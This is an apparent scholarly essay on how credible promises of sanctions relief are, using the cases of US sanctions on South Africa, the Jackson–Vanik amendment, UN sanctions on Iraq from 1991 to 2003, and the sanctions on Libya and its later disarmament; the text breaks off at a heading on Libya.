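State and local governments had their own sanctions, mostly rules against investing in or buying from companies that operated in South Africa. In 1986 the House of Representatives resolved that it did not intend the Act to limit these measures, according to a note in the United States Code's *Anti-Apartheid Program* (2020). In July 1991 Bush could therefore do little more than ask 28 states, 25 counties and 92 cities to lift theirs too, though the Justice Department was considering legal action. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that Tom Bradley, the mayor of Los Angeles,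 urged these governments to ignore the request. Most of them kept their sanctions, judging by a survey described in American Banker's *Despite lifting of South Africa sanctions, states, cities stick to antiapartheid laws*.

By September 1993 a research group in Washington had counted 30 states, 39 counties and 109 cities with restrictions. That was more than the 1991 count, although the two counts may have used different rules. The Mail & Guardian (1993) added that nobody seemed to know exactly how many laws had to change, or where they were.

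These local rules discouraged companies from returning to South Africa even though federal law now allowed it. In the year before Bush's decision, they had led ten American companies to sell their South African operations, despite de Klerk's reforms. When Microsoft opened an office in South Africa in early 1991, the city of Seattle moved to sell its shares in the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Paperwork Helped Bury Apartheid*. American investment in South Africa had fallen from $2.3 billion to $750 million under the federal sanctions. Officials did not expect companies to rush back, and most South African economists thought the relief was mainly symbolic.

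The Christian Science Monitor's March 1990 opinion article *Repeal Local Divestment Sanctions* warned that local sanctions would leave Washington unable to reward real progress. Mandela finally prompted states and cities to act when he called for an end to economic sanctions in September 1993. One large city responded quickly, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Council Votes to End Sanctions Against South Africa*. California took longer because its legislature had adjourned until December. In November Congress repealed most of what remained of the 1986 Act and urged states and cities to drop their own measures. The last federal provisions, a code of conduct for American employers, ended in June 1994.

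### The nuclear demand

From 1975 the United States also punished South Africa over its nuclear programme. It wanted South Africa to join the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which would have opened all its nuclear plants to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency. South Africa refused until 1991 and secretly built six bombs. In Pauly's account, it held out largely because its leaders expected to be punished for apartheid whether or not they signed.

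In August 1977 the Soviet Union told Washington that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. The United States threatened serious consequences, and South Africa called off a planned test and made a promise it did not intend to keep, that it would not develop a bomb. Its embassy in Washington took the threat of UN sanctions seriously, but also thought that American pressure on white-ruled southern Africa had "a momentum of its own" and that giving way would do little to slow it. André Buys, who later led South Africa's working group on nuclear strategy, described the reasoning this way: "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty."

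By September 1985 sanctions were hurting South Africa's economy. A cabinet committee reviewed the nuclear programme, kept the plan for seven weapons and did not consider signing the NPT. The following year an American envoy, Richard Kennedy, told the foreign minister, Pik Botha, that congressional pressure made relief from the broader sanctions depend on political reform.

The 1986 Act partly separated the punishment for the nuclear demand from the rest, which is close to the remedy Pauly recommends for entangled demands. Its ban on nuclear trade could end if the secretary of state certified that South Africa had joined the NPT or accepted inspections of all its peaceful nuclear activities. But the bans on investment, loans and imports would have stayed in place after certification. South Africa might have been able to buy reactor fuel from the United States again, but it still could not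 have sold its own uranium there. The ban on nuclear trade would also have ended if South Africa met the five conditions on apartheid, even if it never signed the NPT.

Pauly presents good evidence that South African officials saw little to gain from signing, but it is less clear that they would have signed if Washington had offered more. In May 1981 Reagan told Botha that he did not favour immediate majority rule, which in effect removed the larger demand. Botha still refused to sign, because he thought speculation about a South African bomb was a useful deterrent. Reagan then eased the nuclear pressure too, so the meeting did not test whether South Africa would have traded its signature for relief. Still, Botha's refusal suggests that the government valued the programme highly for its own sake.

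By the end of 1979 South Africa also had a first device to hide, and inspectors would have found traces of it. In the early 1980s the officials running the programme decided to prolong talks with the agency for as long as possible. South Africa blamed sanctions when it broke off the talks in 1987, but they were at best part of the reason. The embassy's private dispatches from 1977 are better evidence than that public explanation.

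The rival explanation is that South Africa disarmed mainly because its security and domestic politics were changing, not because of American promises. Cuban troops, whom South African forces had fought in Angola, began to leave that country under an agreement of December 1988, and the Soviet threat soon faded. De Klerk also expected a black majority government, and white leaders did not want to hand it the bomb. Pauly accepts this explanation for the disarmament itself and uses the assurance dilemma mainly to explain the earlier refusals.

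Entanglement still affected how de Klerk proceeded. In December 1989 South Africa met the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to discuss the NPT, and found that the three governments could offer little while apartheid lasted. De Klerk had already decided to give way on both the NPT and apartheid, which solved the problem, but few governments under sanctions will be willing to concede everything at once.

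South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991, the day Bush ended the sanctions. By then it had dismantled its bombs, but it did not admit to having built them until March 1993. South African officials had watched inspectors confront Iraq after the Gulf War and feared the same treatment. None of the Act's five conditions concerned nuclear weapons, so admitting to the bombs would not have given Bush grounds under section 311 to keep the sanctions, but the South Africans evidently did not want to rely on that.

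### Jackson–Vanik and Soviet emigration

The Jackson–Vanik amendment is named after Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik, who wanted to help Soviet Jews leave. The United States had already withdrawn normal trade relations (the ordinary tariff rates it gives most countries) from nearly all communist states in 1951. The amendment barred the president from restoring them to any such state that denied its citizens the right to emigrate or charged them more than a nominal tax for leaving.

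The Congressional Research Service's *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment and Permanent Normal Trade Relations* (2023) describes two ways a country could get normal tariffs back. The president could certify that the country met the emigration rules, or could waive them on the ground that doing so would substantially promote free emigration. In either case, the country also needed a trade agreement that Congress had approved. Both kinds of relief had to be renewed every year, and Congress could stop the renewal by joint resolution. To free a country from the amendment permanently, Congress had to pass a law for that country.

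Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union fell from about 35,000 in 1973, while Congress was debating the amendment, to about 13,000 in 1975, the first year under it. It rose to about 51,000 in 1979, fell to around 1,000 a year in the mid-1980s and passed 180,000 in 1990. The law stayed the same throughout, so relations with Washington, and later Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, explain these swings better than the law does.

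Moscow had cancelled its trade agreement with the United States in January 1975 rather than accept the condition. Congress had also put a low ceiling on the government-backed loans the Soviet Union hoped for, so compliance would have brought it less than it had expected. The amendment may still have helped, because it kept emigration on the agenda at every summit and Soviet leaders who wanted better relations knew what Washington would ask for.

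### Who kept the amendment alive for Russia

Russia let its people emigrate and received normal tariffs in 1992. In 1994 President Clinton found that it fully complied with the emigration rules in the Jackson-Vanik amendment. The original dispute was over, but only Congress could remove Russia from the law.

Some members of Congress opposed repeal because they wanted to keep the amendment as leverage over human rights. Others had commercial complaints, and a Russian ban on American chicken in 2002 set back one serious attempt at repeal. Neither group needed a majority, because the amendment stayed in force unless a majority voted to repeal it.

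The practical effect on Russia was small. Its exporters paid normal tariffs throughout, so the remaining burden was an annual review and the insult of still being on the list. The Congressional Research Service similarly expects permanent status to have little short-term effect on trade with Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. Companies planning long-term investments had some reason to worry about the review, but this worry probably made little difference compared with the other risks of doing business in Russia.

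The amendment's limited practical effect also weakened the case for repeal. When a waiver or a yearly certification removes most of a sanction's harm, it also removes most of the urgency of changing the law. The Congressional Research Service lists this limited effect among the possible arguments for leaving the amendment in place.

The amendment began to hurt Americans when Russia joined the World Trade Organization in August 2012. Members must give one another normal tariffs unconditionally, and the amendment prevented the United States from promising that to Russia. The United States would have had to opt out of its obligations to Russia, which could then have denied American exporters the concessions it gave other members. Congress repealed the amendment for Russia that December.

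Congress did so in an act that also created new sanctions. They were named after Sergei Magnitsky, a tax adviser who had accused Russian officials of fraud and died in a Moscow jail in 2009. They barred Russians implicated in his death and other abuses from the United States and froze their assets there. Many members would probably not have voted for repeal without them. The new sanctions applied to individuals, not to Russia's trade, but the Russian government saw a new punishment being imposed as the old one ended. Two weeks later it banned Americans from adopting Russian children.

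The United States suspended Russia's permanent status in 2022, less than ten years after granting it, because Russia had invaded Ukraine. It also suspended the temporary status of Belarus, which had helped with the invasion. In a crisis that severe, permanent relief was little more secure than temporary relief.

### The countries still on the list

The Times of Central Asia notes that Congress repealed the amendment for Ukraine in 2006, six years before it did so for Russia. The amendment still covered eight countries in the summer of 2026. Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan had temporary normal trade relations, while Belarus, Cuba and North Korea had none. Every administration since 1997 has certified that Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan allow free emigration. Members of Congress have introduced bills to exempt these three countries since the early 2000s,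 but none had got out of committee by the end of 2023.

Kazakhstan has lobbied hard for repeal. Its deputy prime minister made the case to members of Congress during a visit to Washington, according to bne IntelliNews' *Kazakhstan renews push for lifting of Jackson-Vanik trade restrictions*. In July 2026 Senator Steve Daines called the amendment a relic of the Soviet era and said he hoped Congress would repeal it for all five former Soviet states by the end of the year, according to the Uzbek news agency UZA (2026). In September Kemelova (2026) was still reporting calls for repeal in the *Astana Times* article *US Lawmaker Urges End to Cold War-Era Trade Restrictions on Kazakhstan*.

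The condition for relief may also have changed. Galkin (2026) reported in *The US May Lift Trade Restrictions on Central Asian Countries*, an article in the Russian magazine *Profil*, that Washington was ready to drop the law, which concerns emigration, if the Central Asian states opened their markets to American goods. Some human rights groups also want to use the amendment for something other than emigration, and in 2020 two of them urged the Senate to press for an end to Tajikistan's certification because of its worsening human rights record.

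### What clear conditions can and cannot do

Both laws stated fairly clearly what the target had to do, but they differed in which side needed Congress to act after the target complied. The bans on South Africa ended once Bush found that it had met the conditions, so opponents of relief needed the votes to restore them. A country that met the Jackson–Vanik conditions got relief for a year, and making that relief last required supporters to get the law changed. Since most bills in Congress fail, this difference probably mattered more than how precisely either law described compliance.

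Clear conditions make a first round of relief more believable. They help a willing president resist new demands, as Bush did, and show the target which steps remain. They work best for steps that anyone can verify, such as repealing a law. Terms like "good faith" and "political prisoner" are open to argument, so whoever decides whether the target has complied still has a good deal of power.

A statute that sets conditions for lifting sanctions cannot make a later legislature vote to lift them. Congress can act quickly when it wants to, as its repeal of the Syria sanctions law showed, but a target cannot secure that vote by compliance alone. If Congress wants its promise to hold even if it later loses interest, the original law has to provide that the sanctions end when a named official or outside body finds that the target has complied. Congress would then give up the chance to ask for something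 more, which many legislators value.

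## Iraq, 1991 to 2003: disarmament without relief

In April 1991 the UN Security Council offered Iraq an end to its oil embargo in return for disarmament. Inspectors would check the weapons, but the embargo would end only once the Council agreed that Iraq had finished disarming. Iraq got rid of nearly all its banned weapons that year, many of them in secret, but the sanctions were still in force when the United States invaded in March 2003. There is good evidence for two explanations. One is that Washington never meant to let the sanctions end while Saddam Hussein ruled, and the other is that Iraq lied so persistently that nobody could tell it had disarmed.

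### The terms of Resolution 687

The UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq in August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. According to Pauly, Iraq had previously imported 70 per cent of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals. After an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, the Council kept the sanctions and set new terms for ending them in *Resolution 687* (1991), which passed by 12 votes to 1.

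Paragraphs 8 to 13 required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and anything usable in a nuclear weapon. Iraq had fifteen days to list what it held, and then had to let inspectors supervise the destruction and accept long-term monitoring. The International Atomic Energy Agency handled the nuclear work, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. Other paragraphs covered the border with Kuwait, stolen property, missing people, compensation and terrorism. Each kind of sanction had its own condition for ending.

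| Sanction | Paragraphs | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on buying Iraqi goods, above all oil | 22 | Council agreement that Iraq had completed the steps in paragraphs 8 to 13, once the Council had also approved a compensation fund |
| Ban on selling civilian goods to Iraq, with exceptions for food, medicine and other essentials | 21 | A Council decision, after reviews every sixty days of the government's "policies and practices", including its compliance with all relevant resolutions |
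| Ban on selling arms to Iraq | 24 and 28 | A further Council decision, after regular reviews of Iraq's compliance and of arms control in the region |

On paper, this comes close to Pauly's remedy for entangled demands, because Iraq could regain its oil income by disarming even if the other disputes remained unresolved. The relief would have been incomplete, since Iraq would still have needed the Council's permission to spend the money on most goods.

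The weak point was the phrase "upon Council agreement" in paragraph 22. The veto let the United States or Britain keep the embargo going alone by declining to agree that Iraq had finished. As with the Jackson–Vanik amendment, the sanctions stayed if nobody acted. Washington also had a reason to be careful with its vote, because Russia, China or France could veto the embargo's return. (The Council later designed a procedure for Iran that removed this second problem.)

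Thomas Pickering, the American ambassador to the UN, negotiated the resolution. In an oral history, ADST's *The 1991 Iraq War* (2015), he recalled offering Iraq "not a date certain, but a condition certain". The Russians and Chinese had insisted that full compliance must bring relief, and Pickering agreed, with Washington's full knowledge, because the resolution could not have passed otherwise. Washington later changed its position, and the State Department instructed Pickering to include the new one in a speech explaining the resolution. He put the two positions in different parts of the speech. Madeleine Albright, the future secretary of state, told him she had gone back and read the speech and was still confused.

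### Sanctions for as long as Saddam Hussein ruled

The new view was public within seven weeks. MEES's *US and UK Affirm No Easing of UN Sanctions* (1991), a report in an oil-industry newsletter dated 20 May, noted that both governments had again ruled out any easing until Saddam was gone. Reporters asked President George H. W. Bush about the sanctions that evening, according to the transcript in the Public Papers of the Presidents, *The President's News Conference With Chancellor Helmut Kohl of Germany* (1991). Bush first promised to abide by the UN resolutions, but when pressed he said that for now he did not want to lift the sanctions "as long as Saddam Hussein is in power".

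Two days later his secretary of state, James Baker, took the same position before Congress. *Baker Says Sanctions Must Stay as Long* (Fletcher and Theodoulou, 1991), in the London *Times*, pointed out that this went beyond the ceasefire resolution. Since the United States had a Security Council veto, Iraq now had good reason to doubt paragraph 22.

On 29 March 1993 the State Department, by then under President Clinton, softened American policy by announcing that it no longer required Saddam's removal before the embargo could end. In *Firm Pressure Is Still Needed Against Saddam Hussein*, a Heritage Foundation paper, Fisher (1993) attacked the change as a mixed signal. By 1994, Pauly reports, France and Russia wanted to lift the sanctions gradually to reward partial compliance, while the United States and Britain held out for complete disarmament. The American and British position was strict,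 but it still matched the condition in paragraph 22.

In *Policy Speech on Iraq*, delivered on 26 March 1997, Albright (1997) rejected the argument that Iraq would earn sanctions relief by meeting its weapons obligations. She said Iraq had to prove its peaceful intentions by complying with every resolution, and that Saddam's intentions "will never be peaceful". She said a new government "could lead to a change in U.S. policy", but she set conditions for that government too, including respect for human rights. She also said the oil trade would have resumed if Iraq had complied early on, which is hard to reconcile with what Bush and Baker said in May 1991.

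Iraq's ambassador, Nizar Hamdoon, quoted paragraph 22 against her in a *Letter dated 27 March 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1997). He had the better legal argument on the oil embargo, because paragraph 21, which let the Council weigh Iraq's wider conduct, covered sales to Iraq, not purchases of Iraqi oil.

In February 1998 Iraq accepted a new agreement on inspections. The Los Angeles Times' *Albright Says Iraq Deal Satisfies Main U.S. Goals* reported that the Clinton administration would block any easing of sanctions even if Iraq kept to the agreement. A State Department spokesman said that Iraq first had to comply with "all relevant resolutions", which included accounting for 600 missing Kuwaitis, and that relief was "a long way off". In October Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made it American policy to remove Saddam's government. When Clinton signed the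 act, he looked forward to "a democratically supported regime".

### How Iraq's leaders reasoned

Pauly infers how Iraq's leaders saw these events mainly from recordings of Saddam's meetings, captured after the 2003 invasion. In August 1991 Saddam complained to his advisers that he had given the Americans everything and received "not even a piece of bread". But he had not given them everything. Hussein Kamil, his son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, had advised declaring only what the inspectors already knew, and Saddam and his officials feared that admitting more would bring further punishment. Iraq secretly destroyed most of what it had not declared, along with the records that could have proved the destruction.

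In November 1993, after two years of refusing, Iraq accepted long-term monitoring. The CIA later concluded that Baghdad had hoped this would end the sanctions immediately. When they continued, Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait in October 1994, hoping that a crisis would split the Council. The United States held the other members together, and he backed down.

Early in 1995 the inspectors returned to questions about missiles that Saddam thought he had settled. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, predicted that when the Americans ran out of technical and legal excuses, they would refuse relief for political reasons. But he had not given up, and in May he argued for admitting to a past biological weapons programme, because France and Russia could not defend Iraq while its account had such a large gap. In July Iraq admitted to the programme but denied having put any of the agents into weapons.

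On 7 August Kamil fled to Jordan and told inspectors and American intelligence about biological warheads for Scud missiles and a rushed attempt to build a nuclear bomb before the Gulf War. Iraqi officials packed the remaining documents into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on Kamil's chicken farm and hinted to inspectors to look there. The CIA later judged this a genuine attempt to admit the truth while saving face, but at the time the episode looked like proof that Iraq had lied successfully for four years. UNSCOM began to investigate how Iraq concealed evidence, and asked to see more military sites and Saddam's palaces.

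By early 1996 Iraq's leaders had largely stopped hoping for relief. One vice president called it "a mere political issue", and another thought the coming American election ruled it out. Lee Feinstein, a State Department official at the time, later agreed that a hostile Congress would have fought any large easing. Saddam told his advisers more than once that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". In the earlier inequality, this puts the chance of sanctions after defiance (q) at one and the chance of relief after compliance (r) at zero, so even a small reason was enough for him to refuse to cooperate. With the weapons gone, he refused mostly to keep foreigners out of his palaces and security offices.

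Iraq announced on 5 August 1998 that it would stop cooperating. At a meeting that Pauly dates to a week before the break with UNSCOM, Saddam said that Iraq had met 95 per cent of the demands in about three years and might take another ten to meet the rest. He assured his colleagues that Iraq was hiding nothing, "not even one screw". American and British threats led Iraq to resume cooperation briefly in November. The inspectors left on 16 December, and four days of air strikes followed. The Iraq Liberation Act cannot explain the August announcement because it was passed later, but Albright's speech came more than a year before the announcement.

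After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched for weapons of mass destruction. Its *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) found that Iraq's capability to make them was "essentially destroyed in 1991". Britain's Iraq Inquiry notes that the group left open a small possibility that some weapons remained.

### The case for doubting Iraq

Nicholas Miller's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (CNAS, 2019) accurately treats Iraq as the first of several countries that Washington kept punishing after they had taken steps to disarm, but it doesn't discuss how Iraq disarmed. Paragraph 8 of Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to destroy its banned weapons "under international supervision", and paragraph 9 required a full list of them. Iraq gave false lists, destroyed weapons with no inspector present and then destroyed the records. Even a Council eager to end the embargo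 could not honestly have agreed that Iraq had completed every step.

Iraq also went to great lengths to conceal its weapons work. At Rashdiya, where it had worked on centrifuges for enriching uranium, it stripped the laboratory to its frame, removed the topsoil and built a replica with no detectable traces of enriched uranium. In September 1991 Iraqi officials held inspectors in a car park to stop them leaving with documents on the nuclear programme. According to Albright, Rolf Ekéus, who ran UNSCOM, still thought in 1997 that Iraq very probably had working Scud missiles. The Survey Group later found no sign that Iraq had kept any after 1991, but Ekéus could not have known that, and he had good reason to doubt Iraq's word after it had hidden its biological programme.

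A 2006 CIA review, which the National Security Archive (2012) obtained, blamed the agency's analysts for not looking at Iraq's behaviour "through an Iraqi prism". If they had, they might have noticed that a government can lie about weapons it no longer has, although Iraq itself had destroyed the evidence they needed.

The Survey Group concluded that Saddam also wanted to rebuild the programmes once the sanctions were gone, so relief might have funded the weapons he had just given up. The evidence for this intention is weaker than the evidence that he disarmed. It rests heavily on interviews with prisoners who feared prosecution, and the Survey Group found no written plan and no source who described an explicit strategy during the sanctions years. The resolution addressed this danger, since the arms ban and the monitoring would have outlasted the oil embargo, but it is unclear whether Saddam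 would have tolerated monitors after getting his oil money back.

### What the evidence can settle

The timing makes it harder to blame Washington for Iraq's early lies. Iraq's first declaration was due on 18 April 1991, a month before Bush's news conference, and Kamil gave his advice that spring. However, American and British officials may have said similar things earlier, since MEES described them as repeating themselves. Iraq also hoped at first to keep parts of its weapons programmes. Saddam briefly ordered the centrifuge work to resume, and Iraq hid missile parts for later use until late 1991. It kept denying the biological programme for two years after the State Department stopped insisting on Saddam's removal, although one announcement may not have reassured him.

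From 1996 the evidence fits the fear of endless sanctions much better. Iraq had little left to hide, American officials were moving away from paragraph 22, and the private talk in Baghdad was that relief would never come. But the sanctions were also hurting less. A UN programme that let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine began in late 1996, and the Survey Group credits it with rescuing the economy. Saddam came to expect that the sanctions would turn into a "paper tiger". He may have given up on the inspectors partly because the sanctions were doing less harm, but the recordings do not show how much this mattered.

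Saddam's private remarks are good evidence of what he thought, but his advisers' agreement is weaker evidence. One of his ministers told the Survey Group that arguing against Saddam's stated position in a meeting "would be suicide".

Pauly argues that Iraq withheld full disclosure mainly because it doubted that sanctions could ever end. That seems right for the later years but too generous to Iraq for 1991. Nobody can know whether the United States would have lifted the embargo for an honest Iraq, because Iraq never gave a full and timely account that would have tested this. Ekéus later said that his approach "would only work if sanctions could be credibly removed", and that removing them would have been too politically damaging for American leaders. If Iraq had made a complete declaration in 1991, Washington would at least have had to defend its veto without citing Iraq's lies.

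### An aim beyond the demand

The United States demanded disarmament, but it also wanted Saddam removed from power and kept weak until then. Albright said in her 1997 speech that sanctions and inspections kept Iraq in a "strategic box". Brent Scowcroft, who had been Bush's national security adviser, said in 2003 that the sanctions had worked in the sense that Saddam never rebuilt his conventional army. A government that values sanctions because they keep the target weak has little reason to want compliance, since compliance removes its grounds for keeping them. Pauly argues that such sanctions are no longer coercion, because they come with no demand that the target change its behaviour.

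The United States wanted both to disarm Iraq and to remove Saddam, and these aims were hard to reconcile. Washington could have let the oil embargo end on proof of disarmament while working against Saddam by other means, but the oil money would have helped him stay in power. Keeping the embargo regardless of disarmament helped leave Iraq, for almost four years after December 1998, without the UN weapons inspectors who were best placed to discover that the weapons were gone.

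In 2002 President George W. Bush began moving forces towards Iraq, and in November Saddam let inspectors back in. Pauly concedes that his theory does not explain this, since Iraq had no new reason to expect relief. Saddam may have given up less by doing so than he would have through earlier concessions, because he no longer had a weapons programme. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whom Cebul and colleagues quote, observed that Washington refused to promise that Saddam could stay in power if he gave up the forbidden weapons. In February 2003 an Iraqi official told Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, that war was coming "whatever we do". The following month Bush gave Saddam forty-eight hours to leave the country, although according to Pauly his private position was that "if Saddam Hussein leaves, we'll go in anyway".

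## Libya, 1999 to 2011: relief delivered, then military intervention

In early 2003, as American forces gathered to invade Iraq, a son of the Libyan ruler Muammar Gaddafi told British intelligence that Libya wanted to discuss its banned weapons. Libya gave them up that December, and by mid-2006 it had received nearly all the sanctions relief it wanted. In 2011 the United States and Britain joined a war that overthrew Gaddafi. The case is some of the best evidence that promises of relief can work, but it is also often cited as a warning against believing them.

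### The suspects and the UN sanctions

On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people, 189 of them American. Three years later the United States and Britain charged two Libyan intelligence agents. Both governments demanded that Libya hand the men over, accept responsibility for its officials' actions, disclose what it knew, compensate the families and stop supporting terrorism. The UN Security Council banned flights and arms sales to Libya in 1992 and froze Libyan assets abroad in 1993. The United States already had much wider sanctions of its own, most of them imposed in 1986.

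By 1998 African governments had decided to defy the flight ban, and a proposal for a UN oil embargo had failed. The United States and Britain adopted a version of Libya's idea, a trial before Scottish judges in the Netherlands, and offered to suspend the UN sanctions as soon as the suspects arrived. Libya spent seven months asking for clarifications, and the UN secretary-general assured it that the two suspects would not be used "to undermine the Libyan regime". The suspects left Tripoli in April 1999, and the suspension took effect.

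Libya had then met one demand out of five. *Dealing with a "Rogue State"* (Schwartz, 2007) is an account by a State Department lawyer who took part in the negotiations. The Council had said it would restore the sanctions if Libya ignored the other demands, but this would not happen automatically. The sanctions stayed suspended for the more than four years Libya took to meet the rest. Schwartz suggests that Washington and London took this risk because other governments would not press Libya for compensation before a court had convicted anyone. In January 2001 the judges convicted one suspect and acquitted the other.

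### Paying the families as sanctions ended

The families' lawyers negotiated compensation directly with Libya. *The Bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 Over Lockerbie*, Pounian's account from the families' law firm, reports that Libya insisted on linking the money to sanctions. In October 2002 Libya offered up to $10 million for each victim, in three instalments. The link to sanctions surprised the American government, which had agreed to private talks without expecting them to involve its own policy.

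| Step that released the money | Payment per victim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| End of UN sanctions | $4 million | The Council ended them in September 2003, and the families received the money |
| End of specified US economic sanctions | $4 million | President Bush lifted them in September 2004, and the families received the money |
| Removal from the US list of state sponsors of terrorism | $2 million | The United States removed Libya in June 2006, after the deadline had passed; Libya paid under a separate deal in 2008 |

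In August 2003 Libya put $2.7 billion in escrow at a bank in Switzerland, to be held until one of these steps released it or the agreement expired. The United States had eight months to take its steps, unless the parties extended the deadline. If it took neither, each family would get only $1 million more, Fox News reported at the time. The families would therefore receive $5 million more each, or about $1.35 billion more in total, if Washington took both steps than if it took neither.

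The families of the Lockerbie victims had done much to keep the sanctions in place. In 1998, the Los Angeles Times' *Victims' Families Lobby Against Libya* described relatives bringing pictures of their dead children to the Security Council to argue against relief. Their lobbying had also helped produce the 1996 law against foreign companies that invested in Libyan oil. The settlement, which the representatives of 269 of the 270 victims accepted, changed the families' interests because sanctions relief would now bring them money. In June 2004, a group of families publicly called for the American penalties to end.

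In Schwartz's account, Libya expected the deadline to make the families push for sanctions relief. The families seem to have thought it would pressure Libya to satisfy Washington quickly, since they would have no reason to support relief once the money was gone.

It is harder to show that the money changed American policy. The US government told the families that their settlement would play no part in its decisions. Bush lifted the economic sanctions on 20 September 2004, when Libya was threatening to cancel $1.3 billion in payments on 22 September, according to The Japan Times (2004). But by then Libya had also dismantled its weapons programmes. Washington kept Libya on the terrorism list past the next deadline, even though this put each family's last $2 million at risk. The payments probably affected the timing of relief and softened opposition to it, but they did not determine whether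 Washington granted it.

In 1999, France told the UN that Libya had met France's separate demands over the 1989 bombing of a French airliner. But when France saw how much the Lockerbie families would receive, it threatened to veto the lifting of UN sanctions unless Libya also paid more for the 1989 bombing. Libya agreed, and the Security Council lifted the sanctions on 12 September 2003. The United States abstained and announced that it would keep its own sanctions, chiefly because of Libya's weapons.

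### How Washington and London reassured Gaddafi

Pauly sees the 1998 arrangement as a good example of disentangling demands, because the UN sanctions now depended on Lockerbie and the American ones on weapons. The separation was less clear in practice, since the 1996 law kept its penalties in place until Libya had met the UN's demands. William Tobey, who worked on Bush's National Security Council staff, recalled that officials were still debating, even after the weapons deal, how to separate the sanctions over weapons from those over terrorism and human rights.

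Libya did not yet trust the United States. In late 2001 or early 2002, while talking to American diplomats, it paid between $100 million and $200 million for a uranium enrichment plant and warhead designs from the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani nuclear engineer. William Burns, who led the American side, found the Libyans "nervous about hidden agendas" and told them that Washington had no interest in changing their regime.

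When serious talks about weapons began in 2003, Bush gave them to the CIA to keep them secret. Stephen Kappes of the CIA and Mark Allen of British intelligence met the Libyans without the knowledge of most of the American government, including John Bolton, a senior State Department official who opposed compromise with Libya. The Israeli government didn't know either. Before the first meeting, a former Israeli prime minister walked into the breakfast room of the Geneva hotel where Kappes was waiting, and Kappes's British colleague had to rush off to intercept the Libyans.

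Keeping the talks secret kept out people who might have wrecked the bargain, but secrecy alone could not show Gaddafi that the British and American negotiators spoke for their governments. The Libyans asked to meet someone more senior than an undercover officer, and Britain sent a diplomat with a letter from the prime minister, Tony Blair. The Libyans also asked for non-aggression pacts, but the Americans and British answered that Libya had to give up its weapons before they would guarantee anything.

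For six months Libya conceded little. In October 2003 the two intelligence services stopped a ship, the *BBC China*, on its way to Libya and removed five containers of centrifuge parts for enriching uranium. Bolton, who did not know about the talks, planned a press conference, but the White House kept the seizure secret. Kappes and Allen flew to Tripoli to tell the Libyans privately. Within two weeks Libya let in a team of experts, although its officials still claimed their nuclear work was peaceful.

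On 20 November Kappes gave the Libyans a recording of Khan and the head of their nuclear programme discussing the enrichment plant. In December a second team of experts saw the warhead designs and the uranium gas that Libya had bought. Like Iraq, Libya admitted roughly what it believed the other side already knew. Its admissions came close to the truth because the other side knew a great deal this time.

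Gaddafi's son later said that the quiet handling of the seizure had convinced his father of American and British good faith. That is plausible, but the evidence from the seizure was also a threat to Libya. Kappes remarked that in other circumstances the secretary of state might have taken it to the UN, as he had done with the case against Iraq. Being caught may have mattered to Libya as much as the reassurance did.

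Then American troops captured Saddam Hussein, and Libya asked to postpone its announcement. Blair telephoned Gaddafi, who feared that the United States would attack once he admitted having the weapons. Blair told him that a clear admission and a commitment to disarm would bring a positive response. On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and allow inspections.

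### Was it the invasion of Iraq?

Bush and his vice president, Dick Cheney, credited the Iraq war with Libya's decision to give up its weapons programmes. During the 2004 election campaign, Cheney often noted that Libya's announcement came five days after Saddam's capture. But the final talks had begun in March, and Libya had revealed its most sensitive secrets before the capture, an event that made Gaddafi hesitate. Martin Indyk, who led the first secret American talks with Libya, wrote that the Libyans had offered to end the programmes as early as May 1999.

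The Iraq war still mattered to Libya's decision to disarm. Libya made its approach in 2003, when an invasion of Iraq was clearly coming, and its 1999 offer is weak evidence that it had already decided to disarm, since it went on to buy an enrichment plant. Pauly accepts that fear made Gaddafi more willing to take a risk. Sanctions also gave him a strong reason to bargain, because Libya was producing half as much oil as at its peak in the 1970s and its oil industry depended on American equipment.

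Pauly argues that fear and economic pressure also needed credible reassurance to produce the deal. This fits the order of events better than the claim that the invasion of Iraq alone produced it, which looks wrong. But there is little direct evidence of what Gaddafi thought. Few American documents are public, and much of the story comes from Gaddafi's son or from officials who had reason to praise their own methods.

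### Relief arrives

Bush began easing the American sanctions in early 2004 and lifted most of the trade restrictions that September. By then Libya had helped to remove all the significant parts of its declared nuclear weapons programme, according to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2004). Most of this relief took nine months, compared with eighteen years for Russia under the Jackson–Vanik amendment. The main American sanctions on Libya rested on executive orders, so Bush did not need a vote in Congress.

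Removal from the terrorism list took longer. Bush had to certify that Libya had not supported terrorism for six months and had promised not to do so in future, and Congress then had forty-five days to review the decision. The removal took effect on 30 June 2006. Schwartz notes that no country had previously left the list under the current law without a change of government.

By then the agreement on the families' last payment had lapsed. The parties had extended it seven times, but Libya refused another extension and took back the remaining money. In June 2006 Libya argued that it owed nothing because it had still been on the list at the end of 2004. VOA reported that American officials conceded this might be technically correct but urged Libya to pay anyway. *Off the Hook?* (Radia, 2006) reported that the families were shocked Washington had agreed to delist Libya without securing the money.

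Washington had given up one of its best means of pressure, but the lawsuits Libya faced in American courts still gave it leverage. In August 2008 the two governments agreed on a $1.5 billion fund for victims of Lockerbie and other attacks. Libya finished paying that October, and Bush restored its immunity from such suits, according to JURIST's *Libya makes final payment to terrorism compensation fund* (2008).

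### Did the intervention break the promise?

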